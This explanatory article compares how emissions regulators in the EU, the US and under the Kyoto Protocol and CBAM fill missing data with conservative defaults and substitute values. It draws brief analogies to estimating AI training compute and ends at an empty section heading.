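# Conservative default values and missing-data rules: from greenhouse gas reporting to AI training compute

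## What is a conservative default value?

A conservative default value is a figure that a regulator publishes in advance for companies to use when they have no accepted data of their own, set at a level unlikely to work in their favour. Such values are common in greenhouse gas regulation, where companies pay for the tonnes they emit and a broken meter or lost laboratory result would otherwise leave a gap in the total. A conservative estimate is similar, but an operator or official works it out for one particular plant after its data have gone missing. The regulation of artificial intelligence now faces a similar difficulty, because some legal duties depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model, and outsiders cannot always find this out.

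### How an emissions report is made

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) covers power stations, heavy industry and airlines. Each year the company that runs a plant, the operator, must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide the plant released, or for the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. Allowances trade on a market, so every tonne an operator reports has a price. "A tonne must be a tonne!" is a proverb from the scheme's early days that the European Commission repeats in *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2025).

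Before the year starts, the operator writes a monitoring plan setting out the meters, samples and formulas it will use. A national authority approves the plan, after which the operator cannot change its method at will. The operator measures throughout the calendar year and, by 31 March of the next year, submits a report that an independent verifier has checked. The operator hires the verifier, but the verifier answers to a national accreditation body. The verifier must be highly, though not absolutely, confident that the report contains no material error. The authority can make its own spot checks and correct the total. The operator surrenders its allowances by 30 September. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) also requires the operator to keep the underlying records for at least ten years.

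Plants that burn fossil fuel seldom measure the gas itself. They usually calculate it:

emissions = fuel quantity × net calorific value × emission factor × oxidation factor

The net calorific value is the energy in a tonne of fuel, the emission factor is the CO2 released per unit of that energy, and the oxidation factor corrects for carbon left in the ash. The Commission's 2025 guidance gives the example of a boiler that burns 182,000 tonnes of lignite, a soft brown coal, in eight batches. The averages are 11.95 gigajoules per tonne, 101.66 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule and an oxidation factor of 99.62 percent, which give emissions of 220,260 tonnes of CO2 for the year. The calculation uses about three dozen separate measurements of coal and ash. If someone lost the records for the largest batch, 25,000 tonnes, and the report left that batch out, the total would omit some 30,000 tonnes of CO2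 that the boiler had emitted.

A value left blank counts as zero, and regulators do not accept blanks. The EU rules allow proxy data, meaning annual values from accepted sources, "for the purpose of ensuring complete reporting". The American greenhouse gas reporting rule, in a copy distributed by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2023), requires a substitute value in the calculation whenever a quality-assured value is unavailable, for example because a monitor broke down or nobody took a fuel sample.

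### Gaps, published defaults and official estimates

The mildest case is a gap in an otherwise good record. If a meter fails for a week, the operator conservatively estimates the missing quantity by a method in its approved plan, and the rest of the report stands. The European Commission's *Making conservative estimates for emissions in accordance with Article 70* (2013) lists what the operator has to disclose about each gap, including the reason, the start and end times and the emissions calculated from the substitute figure. American power plants follow a fixed scale instead. For sulphur dioxide, a plant whose monitors supplied data 80 to 90 percent of the time fills gaps with the highest recent reading, and a plant below 80 percent uses the maximum potential value, according to the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations.

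In other cases the operator never measured the quantity and takes a figure from a published table. The European Commission's *EU ETS Monitoring and Reporting* (2022), a guide for operators, describes quality levels called tiers. For emission factors and similar quantities, the lower tiers permit default values, while the highest requires sampling and laboratory analysis. Some of these defaults come from national inventories and describe a typical fuel, so a default value need not be conservative.

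The EU rules for fuel suppliers contain a conservative default. A supplier has to report the share of its fuel that customers burn in the sectors the rules cover, such as buildings and road transport. If it cannot establish that share at reasonable cost, it may use a default of 1, which treats all the fuel as burned in those sectors. A supplier whose customers burned 70 of every 100 litres in covered sectors would then report all 100. A supplier may use a lower default only if it convinces the authority that the lower figure is more accurate, and it has to justify using a default in a separate report. Border levies on the emissions embedded in imported goods also use published defaults when a producer provides no acceptable data.

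Missing evidence can have the same effect as a missing measurement. In another example from the 2025 guidance, a plant burns pellets made from plastic waste and two sorts of wood. One wood is local bark with a sustainability certificate, and its carbon counts as zero. The other is forest residue from a cheap foreign source. The operator has no proof that the residue meets the same land-use criteria, so it has to treat the residue as unsustainable, even though nobody has shown that it fails them.

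Article 70 of the EU regulation requires the authority to make a conservative estimate of emissions if no verified report arrives by the deadline, if the verified report breaches the rules, or if no verifier has approved the report. According to the Commission's 2013 guidance, the most common reason for a missing report is that the operator forgot to send it or that verification ran late. The data exist in these cases, so the authority can use them without adding a margin for caution. A bankrupt operator may have run its plant for only a few months or not at all, so an estimate based on full output would be far too high. The hardest case is a plant that should have joined the scheme but never did. It has no monitoring plan, so the authority treats all its data as missing, though some useful records may still exist. If the problem affects only one fuel or factor, the authority estimates only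 that part.

### The meaning of "conservative"

Article 3 of the EU regulation defines "conservative" as a set of assumptions meant to ensure "that no under-estimation of annual emissions occurs". Taken literally, this definition could be met only by assuming a plant's physical maximum. The non-binding 2013 guidance offers a workable reading, in which the estimate should equal or exceed the true figure 95 percent of the time.

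The same guidance shows how two parties might get there. An operator and an authority agree that the likeliest value of a missing quantity is 0.0585 and that anything above 0.0595 is extremely unlikely. They treat "extremely unlikely" as the edge of a 99 percent confidence interval, and then shrink the margin to fit a 95 percent interval:

0.0585 + 0.001 × (1.96 ÷ 2.58) = 0.05926

The result is about 1.3 percent above the most likely value. It is slightly stricter than the stated aim because, if the errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies above the upper edge of a two-sided 95 percent interval only 2.5 percent of the time. The Commission considered a simpler flat safety margin but found that no single percentage would be conservative in every case. A margin of 2 percent may be too large for a quantity that follows a steady trend and too small for one that varies with the seasons.

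Whether a conservative value is high or low depends on how the figure is used. When a firm pays for its emissions, the conservative figure is high. When it earns credits, for example for carbon that its forest absorbs, the conservative figure is low, because an overestimate would favour the firm. Both cases arose when the parties to the UN climate convention drafted rules for the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set emission targets for industrialised countries. Their draft decision warns against underestimating emissions and against overestimating either removals by carbon sinks or emissions in the base year (UNFCCC, 2001). Each country's target was a percentage of its base-year emissions, so overestimating them would have allowed it to emit more. A related UNFCCC text lets reviewers replace faulty figures in a national inventory with estimates it describes as "conservative for the Party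 concerned", but only after the country has had a chance to correct the figures itself.

A central estimate aims at the likely value, while a conservative estimate deliberately errs in one direction. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which writes the methods for national inventories, asks in its glossary for estimates that are "systematically neither over nor under true emissions", so far as anyone can judge, and calls this accuracy (IPCC 2019). Its simplest default factors are therefore central estimates. In a briefing on inventories, the development think tank IIED (2023) separates accuracy in this sense from uncertainty, which concerns random error. An estimate can be accurate and still very uncertain if it is as likely to be too high as too low.

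A best estimate and a conservative default can come from the same table. For each fuel, IPCC (2006) gives a default calorific value with the lower and upper limits of its 95 percent confidence interval. Someone compiling a national total would use the default value, while a regulator who wanted a cautious figure could use the upper limit. Operators in the EU scheme must also aim for accuracy in their ordinary data, and they use conservative figures only where those data are missing or would cost too much to collect.

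### What a gap costs

For a firm that pays for its emissions, the effect of a substitute figure comes down to one line:

cost of a gap = (substitute figure − true figure) × price

A hypothetical plant normally emits 100 tonnes of CO2 an hour and could emit at most 150. Its meter fails for 50 hours, and an allowance for one tonne costs €80. If the plant ran normally during the outage, it emitted 5,000 tonnes. If it ran hard, at 130 tonnes an hour, it emitted 6,500. A minus sign marks a gain for the operator.

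| What goes into the report | Tonnes | Cost if the true figure is 5,000 | Cost if the true figure is 6,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −€400,000 | −€520,000 |
| The plant's average | 5,000 | €0 | −€120,000 |
| The average plus 20 percent | 6,000 | €80,000 | −€40,000 |
| The plant's maximum | 7,500 | €200,000 | €80,000 |

If the gap is left blank, the operator gains more from a broken meter the dirtier the plant runs. Filling it with the average would be fair over many accidental failures, but an operator who knows that the plant ran hard still gains. Even a 20 percent margin leaves a gain in the last column. Only the maximum removes the gain in every case, but it imposes a €200,000 charge on an operator whose meter failed during an ordinary week. Much of the argument over conservative defaults is about where to set the value between these rows.

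The authority knows everything in the formula except the true figure. The operator often has a fair idea of it from production logs or from knowing how many shifts it ran. For credits, the credited figure is instead subtracted from the true one. A forest project that removed 1,000 tonnes but receives credit for a cautious 900 loses income on 100 tonnes, or €8,000 at €80 a tonne.

### Training compute

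Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations on real numbers. Developers more often track GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour) and convert them to FLOP, much as a power station converts tonnes of coal to emissions. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. Some laws attach duties to models above a certain amount of training compute. If the log of GPU-hours is missing, or no outsider can check it, counting the compute as zero would place the model below any such threshold, and the developer would know far better than the regulator how wrong that was. The price in the formula has no direct counterpart here, because developers do not pay a regulator for each FLOP. An overestimate hurts them only if it puts the model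 above a threshold.

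## What do emissions rules put in the place of missing data?

American power plants fill gaps in their emissions data using a fixed scale, which gives higher substitute figures to plants with worse measuring records. European operators write their own methods, subject to approval. A separate American programme that only collects greenhouse gas data is more lenient and mostly accepts a best estimate.

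### The American scale for power plants

Large American power plants measure the sulphur dioxide (SO2) in their chimneys. One instrument records its concentration in parts per million (ppm), another records the flow of gas, and multiplying the two gives the mass of SO2 for each hour. Under the Acid Rain Program, a federal trading scheme, the plant needs an allowance for every ton it emits.

The substitute depends first on monitor data availability, the share of the plant's operating hours for which its monitors produced quality-assured data. eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* sets out the calculation, which the plant repeats for every hour of a gap:

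availability = hours with quality-assured data ÷ 8,760 × 100

The percentage is calculated over the plant's last 8,760 operating hours, which is one year for a plant that never stops. For a plant that runs part of the time, the window reaches further back, up to a limit of three years. A plant falls below 95 percent when it is missing data for more than 438 of those hours, below 90 percent when it is missing more than 876, and below 80 percent when it is missing more than 1,752.

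The length of the gap also matters. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* combines the two factors as follows, where a "good" hour is one with quality-assured data.

| Availability | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | Over 24 hours: 90th percentile of the last 720 good hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
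| 90 to 95 percent | Up to 8 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | Over 8 hours: 95th percentile of the last 720 good hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
| 80 to 90 percent | Highest reading in the last 720 good hours | The same |
| Below 80 percent | Maximum potential concentration | The same |

The 90th percentile is the value that 90 percent of the readings do not exceed, and 720 hours is 30 days of continuous running. The maximum potential concentration is a ceiling that the operator calculates in advance from the properties of the fuel, so it does not depend on recent readings. For natural gas, the operator can pair the highest sulphur content with the lowest energy content that its sampling shows. Fuel with less energy has to burn in larger amounts, so the pairing assumes two unfavourable conditions at once.

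This example uses invented numbers to show how steeply the scale climbs, and it leaves out pollution controls, which have their own rules. A plant recorded 210 ppm in the hour before a gap and 230 ppm in the hour after, an average of 220. Over its last 720 hours of valid data, the 90th percentile was 260 ppm, the 95th was 300 and the highest reading was 450. Its maximum potential concentration is 2,000 ppm. At 220 ppm the plant emits one tonne of SO2 every three hours, so if nothing unusual happened during a 30-hour gap, it actually emitted 10 tonnes.

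| Availability | 6-hour gap | 20-hour gap | 30-hour gap | SO2 reported for the 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent or more | 220 ppm | 220 ppm | 260 ppm | 11.8 tonnes |
| 90 to 95 percent | 220 ppm | 300 ppm | 300 ppm | 13.6 tonnes |
| 80 to 90 percent | 450 ppm | 450 ppm | 450 ppm | 20.5 tonnes |
| Below 80 percent | 2,000 ppm | 2,000 ppm | 2,000 ppm | 90.9 tonnes |

A well-run plant needs a few extra allowances for a long gap in its data and none for a short one. At the bottom of the scale, the same 30-hour gap requires allowances for about 81 tonnes that the plant never emitted. Most of the increase comes at the last step, so an operator at 81 percent data availability has far more reason to worry about its next breakdown than one at 91 percent.

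The before-and-after average guards against an underestimate if the plant was emitting more than usual around the time of the gap. Suppose the hourly readings just before and after the gap were 310 and 330 ppm, perhaps because the plant had switched to a coal with more sulphur. The operator would have to use their average, 320 ppm, because it is above the 90th percentile of 260 ppm.

A gap can also raise the substitute values for later gaps, because each lost hour counts against availability for the next 8,760 operating hours. If a plant has already lost 420 hours when the 30-hour gap begins, its availability is 95.2 percent, and it drops below 95 percent after about 18 more lost hours. As worded, the regulation bases the substitute for each missing hour on availability in that hour, so the plant would report 260 ppm for the first 18 hours and 300 ppm for the last 12. After that, it could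 not use the average even for a 20-hour gap until enough of its old gaps had passed out of the window.

The same monitor failure lowers availability more at plants that run only at times of high demand. A plant that runs 2,000 hours a year accumulates only 6,000 hours within the three-year limit, so the operator divides by 6,000 instead of 8,760. A failure lasting 336 operating hours then lowers availability by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points at a plant with the full 8,760 hours.

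The top level still leaves some room for gaming. An operator that knew its plant was about to emit more than usual could switch off the monitor for less than a day and report the average of the cleaner hours on either side. If it did this for 438 hours while emitting at twice the usual concentration, it would hide just under 5 percent of the year's SO2. It would need at least 19 separate gaps, all of them on record, and any further loss of data would push it down to the next level. The scale's designers evidently accepted this limited risk in return for treating ordinary breakdowns fairly.

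### Variations on the scale

The flow of gas up a chimney rises with the plant's output, so an average over all hours would be too low for a gap at full power and too high for one at half power. The operator therefore fills gaps in flow data, and in nitrogen oxides data at plants that produce electricity or steam, using only those of the previous 2,160 good hours in which the plant ran at a similar load. If it has no readings at that load, it takes the highest reading from the next higher load range. Below 80 percent availability, the operator must assume the maximum potential flow regardless of load.

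An operator that burns several fuels can keep a separate history of measurements for each, if it records this choice in its monitoring plan. If data are missing from a period when the plant burned natural gas, which contains little sulphur, the substitute then comes from earlier hours on gas instead of hours on oil. If the plant burned two fuels together and has no separate history for the mixture, the substitute comes from the history for the dirtier fuel.

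eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* sets milder rules for new plants. During its first 720 hours of good data, an SO2 monitor has too little history for percentiles, so the operator fills a gap of any length with the average of the readings before and after it. If the monitor has never produced a good reading, the operator must use the maximum potential concentration from the first hour. This gives a new plant a strong reason to get its monitor working at once, and when it does, the steeper levels don't apply in the first weeks.

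For a few instruments, the cautious substitute is a low value. Some plants measure oxygen in the flue gas and calculate carbon dioxide or heat from it. Less oxygen means that less spare air has diluted the gas, so each cubic metre contains more carbon dioxide. At the top level, an operator with a long gap therefore uses the lower of the 10th percentile and the average of the readings before and after the gap. At the bottom level, it uses the minimum potential value. Moisture readings usually follow the same rule, except where the plant uses a formula in which more moisture leads to higher reported emissions.

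### Carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide monitors use the same four levels, time limits and percentiles as SO2 monitors, but with the maximum potential concentration of CO2 in place of that of SO2. The substitute values probably raise reported emissions by a much smaller proportion for CO2. The sulphur content of coal can vary several-fold between deliveries, while the share of CO2 in flue gas depends mainly on the type of fuel and the amount of air in the furnace, which vary less. With invented figures of 12 percent CO2 normally and a 14 percent maximum potential value, the lowest level would add about 17 percent to the reported CO2 for the missing hours, whereas it multiplied the figure by nine in the SO2 example.

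Missing flow data can inflate reported CO2 more than missing concentration data. The mass of CO2 is calculated by multiplying its concentration by the flow of gas leaving the chimney, and a plant whose flow monitor has fallen below 80 percent availability must report the maximum potential flow for the missing hours. If the plant is running at half load, that may be about twice the real flow, so it would report roughly double its actual CO2 for those hours even if its CO2 monitor worked perfectly.

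### Proof that the pollution controls were running

Many coal plants have a scrubber, which washes sulphur out of the flue gas. A plant with a scrubber might normally emit a tenth of the sulphur it would without one, so when a reading is missing, it is unclear both how much sulphur was in the fuel and whether the scrubber was working. The American rule requires the operator to keep a separate record showing whether the scrubber was working.

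For every missing hour, the operator needs data on how the scrubber was operating, such as the flow of the washing liquid. If those data show that the scrubber ran within its normal range, the operator may use the ordinary scale. If they do not, or if the operator never recorded them, it must report the maximum potential concentration for that hour, even if the plant has 99 percent of its readings.

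Suppose that the invented plant has a scrubber and that its peak of 450 ppm came during an hour when the scrubber was faulty. With the scrubber working, the highest reading in the last 720 good hours was 320 ppm. The operator has also calculated a maximum expected concentration, the ceiling when the scrubber works, of 380 ppm. For a 30-hour gap the operator would report these figures:

| Availability | With records that the scrubber ran properly | Without such records |
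|---|---|---|
| 95 percent or more | 260 ppm | 2,000 ppm |
| 90 to 95 percent | 300 ppm | 2,000 ppm |
| 80 to 90 percent | 320 ppm | 2,000 ppm |
| Below 80 percent | 400 ppm | 2,000 ppm |

At the third level, the operator can use the records to exclude the faulty hour and report the highest reading taken while the scrubber was working. At the fourth, the operator reports the greater of the maximum expected concentration and 1.25 times that highest reading. Here 1.25 × 320 is 400 ppm, a fifth of what the operator would otherwise have to report.

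The operational record rules out the worst explanation for the gap, a scrubber failure, so the rule lets the operator fill the gap with a much lower value, even though nobody could calculate the exact SO2 emissions from the record. An AI developer that had lost its log of GPU-hours but kept its electricity records might be in a similar position. To use the lower value, a named representative of the company must certify in each quarterly report that the scrubber worked properly during the gaps, and the company must hand over the underlying records if an agency requests them.

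An operator with a certified backup monitor can also avoid substitution altogether by reporting the backup's readings, and those hours count towards its availability. A plant with a monitor in front of the scrubber may report that monitor's reading instead of the maximum potential concentration. The figure will still be high because it includes the sulphur that the scrubber removed, but it reflects the fuel that the plant was actually burning. The most accurate substitute is an estimate of SO2 from the scrubber's operating data, which only operators with at least 90 percent availability may use, with approval from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

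### Where no one pays for the tonnes

The federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers more than 8,000 American facilities in many industries. It requires them to report emissions but does not charge for them, so its rules for gaps are simple. Power plants and other units that already report year-round under the system above keep using its scale. For other plants that burn fuel, eCFR's *Procedures for estimating missing data* distinguishes between the properties of the fuel and the amounts that passed through the plant.

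If a laboratory result for the fuel's energy or carbon content is missing, the operator takes the average of the results before and after. If those results were 71 and 73 percent carbon, for example, the operator would use 72 percent. If the next result has not arrived when the report is due, the operator may use the previous result or its best estimate. If a CO2 concentration, gas flow or fuel quantity is missing, the operator uses "the best available estimate" from all its process data, such as electricity output, steam production and operating hours. It must document the method and keep the records.

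The programme does not use percentiles or maximum values to fill gaps, and it does not take past gaps into account. An operator that lost a quarter of its readings follows the same rule as one that lost a single day. This suits a programme meant to provide information, since deliberately high figures would distort the national statistics. But beyond staying within the law, an operator gains little by keeping good records. The rules also do not require an operator choosing among several plausible estimates to take the highest.

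Steelworks face one stricter rule. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for estimating missing data*, a steelworks that calculates its emissions from the carbon entering and leaving the plant must, with one exception, have complete data on the carbon content of its materials. It may estimate a missing monthly tonnage from process data or from its accounts. The difference makes practical sense, because invoices can show how much coke a works bought, while carbon content is harder to reconstruct if nobody took a sample. The programme can therefore forbid gaps in measurements it considers essential, but a firm that breaks such a rule still has no number to put in the formula.

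The programme may shrink, because EPA proposed on September 16, 2025 to remove the obligations of 46 source categories, according to its fact sheet *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). The fact sheet covers the first of two delays to the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions, from March 31 to October 30, 2026. In October, EPA extended the deadline again, to March 10, 2027.

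The rules remain in force in the meantime. A legal briefing, the National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*, reports that EPA still had to consider more than 50,000 comments on the proposal and that its electronic reporting tool was not ready. The deadline for 2026 emissions is still March 31, 2027, three weeks after the new deadline for 2025 emissions. On October 22, two environmental groups sued over the second extension. Under the proposal, only some oil and gas operations would still have to report, and not until 2034. A missing-data rule works only if a firm has to report, and it is now uncertain whether most of these facilities will have to.

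### The European method

Under the EU's emissions trading rules, an operator fills a data gap using the conservative method in its approved plan, not a table of percentiles. If the plan has no method for that kind of gap, Article 66 of the European Commission's 2018 regulation requires the operator to write one and submit it for the authority's approval. The operator may therefore have to improvise the first time a new kind of gap occurs, but should have a method ready for later ones.

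Even before a gap is declared, the operator has to compare its data with those of earlier years, its fuel purchases with its stocks and consumption, and its laboratory results with reference values. It has to decide in advance what would make it reject a figure. When it does reject one, it must correct it without underestimating emissions, so a rejected figure is treated much like a missing one.

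The regulation does not specify how large the margin should be. The European Commission's 2013 guidance, written for an earlier version of the rules, gives a ranked set of methods from a task force on monitoring. The operator should use the best available substitute and add a margin that reflects how much worse it is than the measurement it replaces. The following table applies several of these methods to a hypothetical week in which the main scale for coal failed and each substitute happens to give 10,000 tonnes. The uncertainties are invented. S is the substitute figure and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely past values scatter.

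| What the operator still has | Formula | Figure in the report |
|---|---|---|
| A second record as good as the first | S | 10,000 tonnes |
| A backup scale with 4 percent uncertainty, where the approved method allows 2.5 percent | S + S × (4% − 2.5%) | 10,150 tonnes |
| Steam output, from which coal use can be inferred, with σ of 150 tonnes | S + 2σ | 10,300 tonnes |
| Coal use in earlier weeks, with σ of 400 tonnes | S + 2σ | 10,800 tonnes |
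| Earlier weeks, but no reliable σ, and a margin of 10 percent that the operator has justified | S + S × 10% | 11,000 tonnes |

In the second row, the operator adds only the extra uncertainty, because the approved method already allows for some error. The third and fourth rows use two standard deviations, a common rule of thumb for covering about 95 percent of values. For missing fuel properties, the operator may also take a published value and add the uncertainty stated in the same source, so a factor of 100 with an uncertainty of 3 becomes 103. An operator with fewer than 20 past results for a fuel property uses the highest one.

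Some data gaps fit none of these methods. The guidance gives the example of flaring, the burning of waste gas, which can change unpredictably from hour to hour. In such cases the operator needs an expert opinion, and the expert has to justify why the real emissions could not have been higher than the estimate. The expert must therefore defend an upper limit as well as the most likely value, which is more than an estimate usually requires.

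In the European method, the margin grows with the uncertainty of the particular substitute, so an operator with a good backup scale gets almost no margin even if its main scale fails every month. In the American method, the margin grows with the number of past failures, and the quality of the operator's other evidence matters only in certain cases, such as the scrubber records. Software can calculate the American figure from the plant's own readings, so it is easy to predict and leaves nothing to negotiate. The European figure should be closer to the truth for an unusual plant, but it depends on the judgement of the operator, the verifier and the authority, so an operator that wants a small margin can argue for one.

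European authorities handle repeated failures through supervision. If the verifier reports unresolved breaches or recommends improvements, the operator must normally report to the authority by June 30 on what it has done or plans to do about them. An airline fills data gaps with the alternative method in its monitoring plan or, if that fails, with fuel consumption estimated by an approved tool. If gaps affect more than 5 percent of its reported flights in a year, it must promptly tell the authority and improve its monitoring. Passing this limit does not raise the substitute figure, and the airline may still use estimates for the flights above it.

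### When the authority makes the estimate

Under Article 70 the authority itself must estimate a plant's emissions when no acceptable verified report exists. The operator has then lost control of the figure, although its own records may still supply most of it. The Commission's guidance recommends that the authority proceed in this order:

1. Identify which fuels, emission sources or factors the problem affects, starting from the approved monitoring plan.
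2. Ask the operator for anything that could fill the gap, such as readings from another meter or fuel samples that it has kept.
3. Assess the risk of error, drawing on earlier assessments by the operator and the verifier.
4. Decide whether someone has to visit the site, since some data can only be checked there.
5. Choose a method and a safety margin.

In a typical case, the operator failed to maintain or calibrate a gas meter, so the verifier rejects the report. The authority would look for a second source of gas data, perhaps the supplier's invoices, and then apply the same formulas that an operator uses to fill its own data gap. In another example from the guidance, the operator calculated the emissions of one process by a method that the rules do not allow. The measurements may still be sound, and the authority may only need to recalculate the emissions.

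A verifier may approve a report that still contains errors too small to be material. The authority must assess any that the operator left uncorrected, make a conservative estimate of the emissions where appropriate, and tell the operator what to change, so an operator cannot rely on keeping every error just below the verifier's limit.

The authority's duty has since widened. Better Regulation's *Determination of emissions by the competent authority*, which reproduces the article in force since January 2025, also covers the non-CO2 effects of aviation, the warming that aircraft cause other than by emitting carbon dioxide. A parallel article covers suppliers of heating and road fuel. When an authority estimates a supplier's emissions, it must also consider how far the cost would pass to consumers, and weigh that against the usual preference for a high figure. A supplier that failed to report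 might add the price of an inflated estimate to its customers' bills, and households would then pay for the supplier's failure to report.

It is unclear how often authorities use Article 70. The Commission's officials named late reports as the most common cause but published no counts with their guidance. If most estimates only replace a late report with the same data, few operators will have paid a margin, and the article's main effect is to ensure that every plant has a figure. If many estimates involve missing or rejected data, operators will have learned what a margin costs.

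### National inventories under the Kyoto Protocol

The UN climate convention's Kyoto Protocol applied a similar remedy to governments. Reviewers replaced faulty figures in a country's emissions inventory with conservative ones, called adjustments. A country could lose emission rights if an adjustment lowered its base-year figure or raised a later one.

A hypothetical country reports 100 million tonnes for its base year and has promised to keep its emissions at 92 percent of that level, or 92 million tonnes a year. Reviewers find no sound basis for the 10 million tonnes it reported from landfills in the base year and substitute a cautious 8 million. The base-year total falls to 98 million tonnes and the annual limit to 90.2 million. Over five years, the country is allowed to emit about 9 million tonnes less than it had planned, because of weak records that might be decades old.

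Suppose the same country later leaves a source out of its report for a year covered by the target. The reviewers think the source probably emitted 5 million tonnes but enter 6 million to be safe. The country now has to account for 6 million tonnes it did not report, including a 1-million-tonne margin for uncertainty. It can avoid that margin by supplying a defensible estimate of its own before the reviewers finish.

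## What is charged when a producer shows no acceptable data?

Since January 2026 the EU has charged importers for the emissions from making certain goods abroad. An importer whose supplier has no verified data pays based on a default value, which is the average for the country of origin plus a mark-up. The United Kingdom will start a similar levy in January 2027 and will use one default value for each product, regardless of origin.

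The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) is a levy on imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. It is meant to prevent carbon leakage, the movement of production to countries with weaker climate rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023), an importer owes one certificate for each tonne of CO2 equivalent embedded in its goods, and the certificate price follows the price of allowances in the EU's own emissions trading scheme. The importer may subtract an amount for the free allowances that EU plants still receive, and another for any carbon price already paid abroad.

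No importer has yet paid for a default value. Importers have been building up an obligation for 2026 goods all year, but certificates go on sale only on 1 February 2027, as Silva (2026) reports in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. The first declarations are due by 30 September 2027.

For everything except electricity, the importer can declare either the plant's actual emissions, confirmed by an accredited verifier, or the default value. The 2023 text allowed default values only if the actual emissions could not be adequately determined, but an October 2025 amendment removed that condition. An importer may now use the default if it is cheaper, even when the supplier keeps excellent records. In contrast, an American power plant with a working monitor has to report what the monitor measured.

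### How the EU calculates the default

The regulation's formula for goods other than electricity is simple:

default value = average emissions per tonne of the product in the exporting country × (1 + mark-up)

For most goods the mark-up is 10 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028. These figures come from an article by McCloskey, a steel price service, reproduced in EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote*. For fertilisers the mark-up is 1 percent. If a country has no reliable data for a product, the Commission uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions per tonne among those with reliable data.

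The results differ widely between countries. Shanghai Metals Market's *What does CBAM add to a tonne of steel?* gives the charge on hot-rolled coil, a basic sheet steel, for an importer that used default values in the third quarter of 2026:

| Origin of the coil | Charge per tonne |
|---|---|
| India | €278 |
| Countries without a value of their own, such as Egypt and Malaysia | €257 |
| China | €179 |
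| Thailand | €168 |
| Vietnam | €103 |
| Japan | €80 |

The calculation for Indian coil, at a certificate price of €80, runs as follows:

(4.708 − 1.370 × 0.975) × €80 = €270

The default value, including the mark-up, is 4.708 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of coil. The benchmark for efficient European blast-furnace production is 1.370 tonnes, and importers may deduct 97.5 percent of it in 2026 to match the free allowances of EU plants. McCloskey reported a sale of Indian coil to an Italian buyer in December 2025 at about €430 a tonne. At that price, a default charge of €270 would have raised the buyer's cost by more than 60 percent.

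The Commission's Joint Research Centre built the first set of averages from public energy statistics, and a draft came out in November 2025. European steelmakers thought many of the values too low, particularly for China, while importers thought them too high, particularly for Indonesia. The Commission then checked them against the reports that importers had filed during the levy's trial period. According to EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*, it adopted the 90th percentile of the reported values for a product and country if it had more than 30 usable reports, the country supplied more than 3 percent of imports, and that percentile was higher than the research centre's figure. It also capped the change in any value at 400 percent, according to EUROMETAL's *EU Commission looks to update methodology for CBAM default values*.

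For products revised in this way, the "average" is already a cautious figure before the mark-up. If a country's reports average 2.5 tonnes and their 90th percentile is 3.0, the 2028 default would be 3.25 tonnes based on the average and 3.9 based on the percentile. The higher default probably exceeds the emissions of nearly every plant that reported.

The published tables also contained mistakes. Officials made transcription errors while assembling them in a hurry, according to the recitals (stated reasons) of a correcting regulation of July 2026. The recitals appear in Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2026), a page from a Norwegian register of EU law. Officials had left out values for some products from Albania, Zambia and several other countries, so importers had to use the general fallback, which was as high or higher. The corrections apply retroactively, so a firm that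 priced a contract on the old tables may owe a different amount for goods it has already sold. The regulation also deleted the columns that included mark-ups, because rounding could make them inconsistent, and left the CBAM registry to calculate the final figures.

The fallback is strict for some products and lenient for others. It puts the charge on hot-rolled coil from Egypt close to the charge on Indian coil. For a common stainless steel, the charge on Indonesian material is about €626 a tonne under the country's own default but about €322 under the fallback, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *SMM Launches Stainless Steel CBAM Calculator*. Indonesian exporters would therefore pay about half as much if the Commission had no reliable data on their country. A government in that position has little reason to improve its industrial statistics.

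### Why add a mark-up?

The Commission's official reason for the mark-up is that a country's average is too low for any plant dirtier than the average, and the mark-up is meant to cover the difference. This reasoning is in the recitals of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2621, which sets the default values. The recitals appear in Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2025). Officials could not easily verify data from individual plants abroad, so they used how far EU plants deviate from the EU average to estimate the likely differences. They phased the mark-up in to avoid sudden price rises and because there might be too few verifiers in the first years.

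People in the trade usually describe the mark-ups on default values as a penalty. McCloskey wrote of "a punitive element to incentivise the disclosure and use of actual values". Fastmarkets, another price service, called them an additional penalty, but reported that the Commission's November 2025 draft presented them as compensation for problems in calculating the defaults.

The details fit neither account perfectly. Plants probably don't differ by the same proportion in cement, steel and aluminium, so a mark-up based only on those differences should vary by product. The fertiliser mark-up has little to do with differences between plants. The commissioner Stéphane Séjourné explained it as an exception "to avoid price increases", according to S&P Global's *Fertilizer goods gain lower markups to default values, to curb price increases* (2025). But a mark-up designed only to make firms report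 would have to be high enough to leave even the dirtiest plants worse off using the default than reporting their emissions, and 30 percent may not be.

European fertiliser makers wanted a higher figure than the flat 1 percent, which their association, Fertilizers Europe (2025), said would seriously weaken the levy. Its director general said that keeping the 1 percent indefinitely would discourage foreign producers from reporting their real emissions, particularly producers whose footprint is above their country's average.

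### Which plants gain from the default?

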